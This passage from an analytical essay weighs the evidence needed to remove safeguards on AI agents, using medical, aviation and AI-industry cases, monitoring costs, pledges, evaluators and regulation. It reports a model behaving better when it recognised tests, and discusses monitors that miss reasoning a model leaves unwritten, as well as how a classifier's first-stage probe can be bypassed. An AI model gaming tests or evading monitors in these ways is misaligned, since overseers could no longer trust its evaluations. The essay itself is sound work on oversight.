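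Ghanem says nobody has yet measured shared failures across writing, defending and testing software together, but studies of pairs of models suggest that such failures occur. A company that removes one safeguard because another remains should therefore check that the two don't fail on the same actions.

### One radiologist instead of two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could make the second reading unnecessary for most women. Researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

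Lång and colleagues published a planned safety analysis in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2023, after about 80,000 women had been screened. They had decided beforehand that AI-supported screening must find more than three cancers per 1,000 women to count as safe, and it found 6.1. Hernström and colleagues reported on the full group in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
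|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms, as a share of women screened | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Screen readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than those in the other group. But some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so finding more doesn't prove that screening with AI misses less. The better measure is the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. After two years of follow-up, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 82 interval cancers in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the other (1.76 per 1,000).

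The difference could be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. But the researchers had set out to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher, and the data narrowly supported that.

MASAI compared women who had the old protection with women who didn't, so it avoided the problem of relying on a record made under the safeguard. It could also count failures, instead of waiting for a record with none, because interval cancers affect more than one woman in 1,000. A company could run the same kind of trial on approval prompts and learn a lot about deleted files and broken builds, but a trial of that size would reveal nothing about a disaster that happens once in 100 million actions.

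The trial kept a radiologist for every scan and a second one for the riskiest, which makes it good evidence for moving human attention to where it matters most but weaker evidence for removing people altogether. It tested one AI system in one country, so a hospital with different software or less experienced radiologists can't assume the same results.

### One pilot in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, which would let airlines operate long flights with fewer pilots. The cruise is the least busy part of a flight, and automation does most of the flying. A consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre studied the idea for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In 2025, EASA concluded from this work that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that single-pilot cruise would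 be as safe as flying with two pilots.

The concerns about leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit included that pilot falling ill or asleep, and a resting pilot needing time to become fully alert when called back. A lone pilot also has nobody to check their actions and can't easily leave to use the toilet. Airlines' excellent safety record is little evidence that one pilot would be safe, because they earned it with two pilots in the cockpit. When one pilot corrects the other, there is usually no accident report, so it is hard to count how often the second pilot was needed.

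EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove the second pilot during cruise, though it didn't find that single-pilot cruise was dangerous. The burden was reversed on the night before the Challenger launch, when engineers who wanted to delay had to prove that launching was unsafe. EASA turned to how better cockpit technology could help two pilots, which might eventually supply the missing evidence.

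### OpenAI's conditions for its own training

The ETOPS and MASAI cases had five conditions in common. Somebody set a threshold before seeing the results and measured failures directly. People other than the seller judged the evidence. The safeguards were loosened in small steps, and the loosening could be reversed. Single-pilot cruise could also have been introduced in small steps, but its supporters couldn't meet the threshold.

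OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these documents would become safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

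According to 卜, someone from outside the training team would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report with their own estimate of the risk, and the team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any of them could veto the run. If staff didn't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. A week earlier, a run had continued for hours after a person began reviewing an alert. The rule would have helped then only if acknowledging an alert isn't enough to keep a run going.

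| Condition | Twin-engine flights | MASAI | OpenAI's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set beforehand | Engine shutdown rate for each diversion time | Minimum detection rate, and at most 20% more interval cancers | Deadline for responding to alerts |
| Failures measured | In-flight shutdowns | Interval cancers in both groups | Alerts and investigated incidents |
| Who judges | Aviation regulator | Academic researchers | OpenAI's senior leaders |
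| Small steps | 60, 120 and 180 minutes, then longer | One reader only for lower-risk scans | A review before each stage |
| Way back | Regulator can withdraw approval | Double reading still in use | Automatic pause |

In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller ones to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before its release to customers. During training, the company relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring, including a ban on live internet access, because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm." It relies more on the model's alignment as the model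 gains access to more systems.

This is a sensible order for loosening safeguards, but two of the conditions are weak. A deadline for answering alerts is useful, but it doesn't set a maximum failure rate for giving a model more access. Everyone with a veto also works for OpenAI, whose research a veto would delay. OpenAI plans to make the leaders of a run answerable for its safety case in their performance reviews, and to give auditors enough access to verify that case. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may also oversee the decisions. These checks are worth having, but an aviation regulator is in a better position to refuse because it doesn't share the airline's deadlines or profits. thezvi doubts the proposal would be enough, but thinks carrying it out in full would put developers far ahead of where they are now.

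### What other evidence can add

AI companies can object that these requirements for a track record are too strict, because they have other evidence. Red-teaming, in which people or models deliberately attack a system, produces thousands of attacks that might take years to arise in ordinary use. An auditor can check that a company has counted its failures honestly and that a sandbox is closed. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may show why the model behaved well.

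Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that when researchers suppressed internal activity related to recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Its good results had therefore depended partly on recognising tests, which no number of clean runs could have shown. OpenAI measures how reliably its monitors can detect mistakes and misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out, so a company should know which kind it has before it relies on reading the reasoning.

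Such evidence can shorten the record a company needs. Suppose that the agent either never does harm or does harm at some fixed higher rate. The company's other evidence determines how likely the higher rate seems at the start, and 30,000 clean actions then reduce that doubt:

| Higher rate | Doubt before the record | Doubt after 30,000 clean actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | About 5% |
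| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | About 0.6% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | Just under 10% |

Good evidence beforehand and a clean record work well together when failures are fairly common, but when failures are very rare, a clean record barely reduces the company's initial doubt. Strigini makes the same point about cars, where confidence after safe driving depends heavily on prior confidence.

Confidence must then depend almost entirely on the earlier evidence, which is hard to turn into a number. Red-teamers who find no way through may have missed one, and their success rate doesn't show how often real attackers will try. Interpretability can expose a reason for distrust, but no current method can certify that a model will fail less than once in ten million actions. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining different kinds of evidence raised confidence, but not dramatically. Zhao, Salako and colleagues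 are somewhat more hopeful. In *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (2020), they developed a way to add prior knowledge to an operating record without becoming dangerously optimistic, though they accept that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini observes that even in regulated industries, claims from expensive analyses that accidents are improbable enough to allow operation are often mistaken, though he doesn't attribute this to wickedness.

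Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to depend on extreme reliability. British nuclear guidance at the time barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate protections. The shop could take the same approach by keeping backups that the agent can't touch and narrowing its permissions until no single action can cost more than $20,000. The reviewer would then break even at a failure rate of 1 in 40,000, and the shop would need 120,000 clean actions, instead of 600,000, to justify removing it. That would take two months at 2,000 actions a day, possibly less time than the developer would take to replace the model.

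## Can external enforcement last while its cost is visible?

A company that waits for good evidence will have to keep some of its safeguards for years, because it can't realistically collect a record that would justify removing them. Meanwhile, its engineers, managers and competitors can see what those safeguards cost. Some people doubt that any company can keep them for long.

### The case for giving up on external safeguards

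The pessimistic argument runs as follows:

1. External safeguards cost compute, time or blocked work every day.
2. The people who pay these costs seldom see the harm that the safeguards prevent.
3. A rival can drop the same safeguards and sell a faster or cheaper product.
4. The company that bears the cost also decides whether to keep the safeguards.
5. Companies will therefore drop them sooner or later.
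6. Trained trustworthiness has no daily cost, so it is the only protection that will last.

Herley argued for the first two premises in computer security, and Repenning and Sterman described the second in ordinary companies. Anthropic accepts a version of the third in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which warns that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Narayanan and Kapoor expect competition to end the approval of every action but are more hopeful about monitoring. None of them concludes that only trained trustworthiness will last.

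The usual reply is that nobody can yet verify a model's trained trustworthiness well enough to rely on it alone. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Anthropic (2026) concedes that the science of model evaluation can't always determine whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. A model's character is probably even harder to test than its capabilities. The research firm IDC, quoted by ITWeb, warns that every model can get around controls embedded in its own context.

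This reply shows that external safeguards are still needed, but not that companies will keep them. Both sides could be right, in which case companies will drop safeguards they still need.

The sixth step of the argument is also weaker than it looks, because training a model to be trustworthy costs money too. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the model's alignment, and began moving more than 100 employees to safety work. Users never see costs like these because the developer pays them before release. But a rival can save money by skipping the work, and the developer has to repeat it for every new model, so premises 3 and 4 also apply to trained trustworthiness.

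*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that researchers have sketched how a safety case for a possibly untrustworthy model could rest on external safeguards, but that nobody has demonstrated such a case.

For external safeguards to last, at least one of the first four premises has to stop being true. Each of the main remedies attacks a different one:

| Remedy | Premise it attacks | Evidence in late 2026 |
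|---|---|---|
| Cheaper safeguards | 1 | Measured savings at one developer |
| Planted tests, near-miss reports and published counts | 2 | Long use in aviation, little in AI |
| Voluntary promises | 3 | Companies copy each other, but one major pledge is gone |
| Independent evaluators | 4 | A field experiment on pollution audits; AI schemes have only begun |
| Binding rules and liability | 3 and 4 | A long record in older industries; few AI duties in force |

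### Making safeguards cheaper

The best evidence for any of these remedies comes from classifiers that Anthropic uses to stop people from extracting information about chemical, biological and similar weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first generation. One classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer as the model produced it, and either could block the exchange. On automated tests, the share of attacks that the system refused rose from 14% to over 95%. The classifiers raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary traffic it refused by 0.38 percentage points.

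Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, say that these costs limited how widely the system could be used. Their replacement works in two stages:

1. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, scores every exchange. The model has already computed this activity, so the probe costs almost nothing.
2. If the score is high, a separate classifier reads both sides of the conversation. The system combines the two scores and decides whether to block the exchange.

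Only about 5.5% of traffic reaches the second stage. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new system adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop in refusals, but the comparison is with the figure from the 2025 paper. Cunningham and colleagues also give results for a first-generation system that they tuned to refuse less, and for two intermediate designs:

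| System | Relative compute | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

By this comparison, refusals fell by about a third. The system that uses the least compute refuses about 140 more requests per million than the design before it, a small increase given that it cuts compute by a factor of eight.

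The apparent gain in security is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in the cheapest system in about 198,000 attempts. At the first generation's rate, they would have expected to find three or four, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The results therefore support the claim that the system became much cheaper without becoming noticeably easier to break, but they are weak evidence that it became harder to break.

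Using less compute in this way may weaken protection in ways that these tests don't measure. About 94% of traffic never reaches the stronger classifier, so an attack that gets past the probe gets past the whole system. OpenAI's monitoring deals with this by having its reviewer check a random sample of what the first stage passes. The probe also depends on the internal activity of the model it guards. Its mistakes overlapped less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' mistakes overlapped with each other, which is an advantage against human attackers. But if the model itself were the danger, the probe would be less independent than a separate reviewer.

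If monitoring cost the online shop 1% of inference instead of 20%, checking an action that takes $2 of inference would cost two cents instead of 40. With losses of $20,000 per harmful action, the reviewer would remain worth its cost until the agent's failure rate fell below 1 in 800,000, instead of 1 in 40,000. The agent could therefore become twenty times more reliable before the shop again had to decide whether to keep paying for the reviewer.

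It isn't clear that monitoring agents can become this cheap. Anthropic's classifiers detect a narrow range of subjects in conversations, while an agent's monitor has to determine whether a long series of varied actions is leading to harm. A cheaper classifier also doesn't reduce the burden of approval steps, which mostly take up people's attention.

### Making the benefit visible

Airport security staff have the same difficulty as the engineer with her approval prompts, because almost every bag is harmless. For more than twenty years, airports have used software that inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, a method called threat image projection. Whether the screener reports the weapon or misses it, she then sees a message that it was a test. The airport learns what share of weapons each screener catches without waiting for a real one.

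These images, like the test cases inserted among mammograms, are probably more useful for measuring people's attention than for improving it. They measure it imperfectly, because screeners can learn to recognise the images in the software's library.

AI companies could use the method on software as well as people. *Comprehension Audits* describes a proposal by Chan and colleagues for "oversight red-teaming", in which a company directs an AI system to subvert the company's research, for instance by sabotaging experiments, and checks whether the safeguards in use detect it. They also suggest checking how much human and automated review past serious defects had received.

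A planted test shows how well a safeguard works, but to learn how often it is needed, the company has to count real blocked actions. On the shop's original figures, its reviewer blocks 80 harmful actions in a million, which prevents $1.6 million of losses at a cost of $400,000. Those figures give the head of security a much stronger case in a budget meeting than a report that nothing happened that year.

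The count of blocked actions has to leave out false alarms. Even if the reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, a manager who counted those blocks would exaggerate the benefit fiftyfold. The figures would also be a poor guide to rare disasters. Managers might learn more from a short description of what the worst blocked actions would have done than from the average loss.

Near-miss reporting can extend beyond a single company. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which runs the reporting system but has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, except for accidents and crimes. The system has collected more than two million reports.

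AI has nothing comparable. ITWeb reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022, while OpenAI alone has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. The two sources may count differently, but the public database is almost certainly missing most incidents.

Developers have good reasons not to publish their near misses. Doing so makes a company look more dangerous than a rival that doesn't count its own, and prosecutors may use the reports. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into incidents involving its models. An investigation is appropriate after a real breach, and aviation's protection wouldn't cover one either. But developers will probably publish few reports of harmless mistakes unless those reports have some protection.

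### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Promises are meant to address the third premise. If each developer knows that the others will keep a safeguard, none has to fear losing business by keeping its own. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023, when it committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer includes that commitment.

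Anthropic gave three main reasons. It found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to argue publicly for joint action. Governments had begun to put competitiveness ahead of safety. And some protections that more advanced models would need, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve.

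Anthropic's underlying fear was that it would fall behind competitors. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The policy acknowledges that the situation it describes, in which one developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up the pledge in response to pressure it only expected.

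Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old pledge was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor went ahead without similar ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the same day as the new policy, notes that the company could always revise its commitments. Anthropic loosened a promise about future safeguards, but Williams and Freund stress that it didn't lower any protection already in use.

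They see a good argument for the change, because a company that must pause when it declares a model dangerous has a reason not to declare it. Without the pledge to pause, Anthropic can admit that a risk is high and still proceed, which is more honest but doesn't stop the model from being released. They reacted negatively at first and later became more positive, though they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. By contrast, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI announced stronger monitoring after the Hugging Face breach while rewriting its main safety framework.

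Anthropic replaced the pledge with regular risk reports and public goals that it grades itself. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records one success. Anthropic finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its classifiers almost three months early. But few people in a company object to building a useful tool, so a goal that required Anthropic to delay a profitable model would be a harder test.

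In the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong protections that it hasn't yet matched. The version dated 8 July still includes the appendix on competitors. As with the two firms in the prisoner's dilemma, these promises work only if each company can see what the others are doing, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell.

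### A delay that investors didn't punish

Anthropic's decision to postpone early training of its next model from November to January complicates the pessimistic argument, because no pledge required the delay. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies can also compete to be more responsible. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. The anecdote is self-serving, but companies do copy each other's safety policies. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's.

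Investors didn't punish the delay either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors think about safety, and traders may have been buying because of weekend rumours that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company's value had already fallen from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to about $1.3 trillion.

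A six-week delay may also be short enough for a company to tolerate. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers the delay substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If so, a company could accept one such delay more easily than a safeguard that slowed its research by six weeks every year.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House in an attempt to bind several rivals at once. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

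Having six signatories is better than having one, because a company that keeps to the accord loses less to rivals that also keep to it. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A signatory that weakened its monitoring would risk embarrassment if anyone found out, so the accord's value depends largely on what the auditors can see and publish. The accord also doesn't cover Chinese developers, whose models Amodei estimates are about six to twelve months behind American ones.

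### Who pays the evaluator

Embedded evaluators could make such promises easier to check. They are outside experts who work within a developer, with access similar to an employee's, so they can watch training, question staff and examine safeguards that customers never see. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having them. If evaluators had been at OpenAI in June 2026, they might have asked why a run was continuing after an alert, but they would have needed authority to intervene.

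Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes two objections: Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer they have other significant business with.

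Anthropic's policy sets standards for a related job, reviewing its risk reports from outside. A reviewer must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and should not be a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Accenture has thousands of other clients, so it arguably meets the second standard more easily than a small evaluation company. But a partner that sells services built on Claude has an obvious reason to want Claude to look safe.

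External oversight that developers don't pay for has weaknesses too. METR, a nonprofit, assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Nonprofits that rely on donations may be too small to watch every developer. Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, and it acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and payment.

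A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who pays auditors affects how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

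Measuring smoke from a chimney is much simpler than judging whether a monitoring system works, and these factories also faced a regulator that could penalise them. Still, the experiment is better evidence than anything yet available from AI companies, and it supports the open letter. The accord's external auditors would be more credible if the developers paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the work.

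Evaluators also need the power to stop work or releases. *Comprehension Audits*, for example, proposes that independent auditors pick an important piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could, and repeated failures would suspend the team's right to release anything. This would directly counter the fourth premise, since the people in a hurry would no longer decide whether to continue. It remains a proposal, and the paper reports no known published scheme at a leading developer that makes such understanding a condition for continuing.

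### Rules that a company can't waive

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, so that people can oversee them effectively. It mentions automation bias and calls for a way to interrupt the system. But this may not amount to an external safeguard, because the article doesn't specify how well the overseers must understand the system, and a person with a stop button may still approve everything. Most coding agents also fall outside the high-risk categories.

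The duty was due to apply to many of these systems from August 2026. In July, the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had argued that the technical standards weren't ready, which is a fair reason for a delay, but it was also responding to companies' complaints about the burden of regulation. Legislators, like managers, can feel pressure from visible costs, and here they felt it before the duty had even taken effect.

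American states have moved faster, mostly by requiring disclosure. California makes large developers publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. The threat of fines makes a voluntary promise partly binding, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. OpenAI's framework under that law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, commits the company to withhold a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. However, OpenAI decides what is acceptable and can change the framework if it publishes its reasons.

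These rules focus on catastrophes. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, such as an incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. An agent that deletes an online shop's database does far less harm than that. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires safety frameworks, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, but nobody will know how much auditors can change until they have examined a developer and found a problem.

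Amodei wants federal law to go further. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and regulators could block their release and internal use. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. The difference shows how much more a company will accept when its competitors have to do the same. But the federal government has so far preferred voluntary agreements.

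Liability instead leaves the choice of safeguards to the company and makes it pay for the harm. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply product liability rules that explicitly cover software. The rules let people claim for injury, damaged property and lost personal data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They don't cover the loss of data used for professional purposes, so if an agent wiped the shop's customer records, the shop would have to rely on its contract with the developer.

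Insurance could bring the cost of rare disasters into everyday decisions. If insurers charged lower premiums to companies with a sandbox and a working monitor, those companies would have a visible saving to weigh against the cost of the safeguards. Insurers did something similar for steam boilers in the nineteenth century, when they inspected the boilers they covered. But in November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including Great American and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Insurers may cover these claims once they have enough data to price them, which is another reason to record near misses.

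### Does caution fade after an accident?

AI developers tightened many safeguards in the second half of 2026, and it is too early to know how many will remain in two years. Older industries offer some warnings. NASA reorganised its safety programme after the Challenger disaster. Seventeen years after Challenger, the shuttle Columbia broke apart because foam had damaged its wing. Managers had come to accept this kind of damage on earlier flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that schedule pressure and a weak response to warning signs had returned.

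Lawmakers can loosen legal rules too. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States imposed stricter rules on banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018, Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, whose assets were between the two thresholds, failed in 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the looser approach had impeded supervision.

Some evidence points the other way. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) found that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. But a launch failure destroys an expensive rocket in public, and most failures of an AI agent are far easier to forget.

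Whether a safeguard lasts may depend on how much daily effort it takes. After the Challenger accident, engineers redesigned the booster joint, and no booster joint failed on the 110 shuttle flights that followed, even as NASA's vigilance declined. Airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of September 2001 and still use them. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out behind one of these doors and crashed the aircraft, killing everyone on board. European regulators then recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times, so a cabin crew member had to come in whenever a pilot left. A year later, they let airlines decide whether to keep the practice after assessing the risks, and German airlines dropped it in 2017.

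The airlines gave reasons for this change, including the risk of opening the door more often, so it may have been justified. A few cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest which of OpenAI's new safeguards are more likely to be relaxed. Its offline training environment resembles the door, because researchers may hardly notice it once they have adapted. The 30-minute deadline for disproving an alert is more like the second person in the cockpit, because it interrupts someone's work every time it applies.
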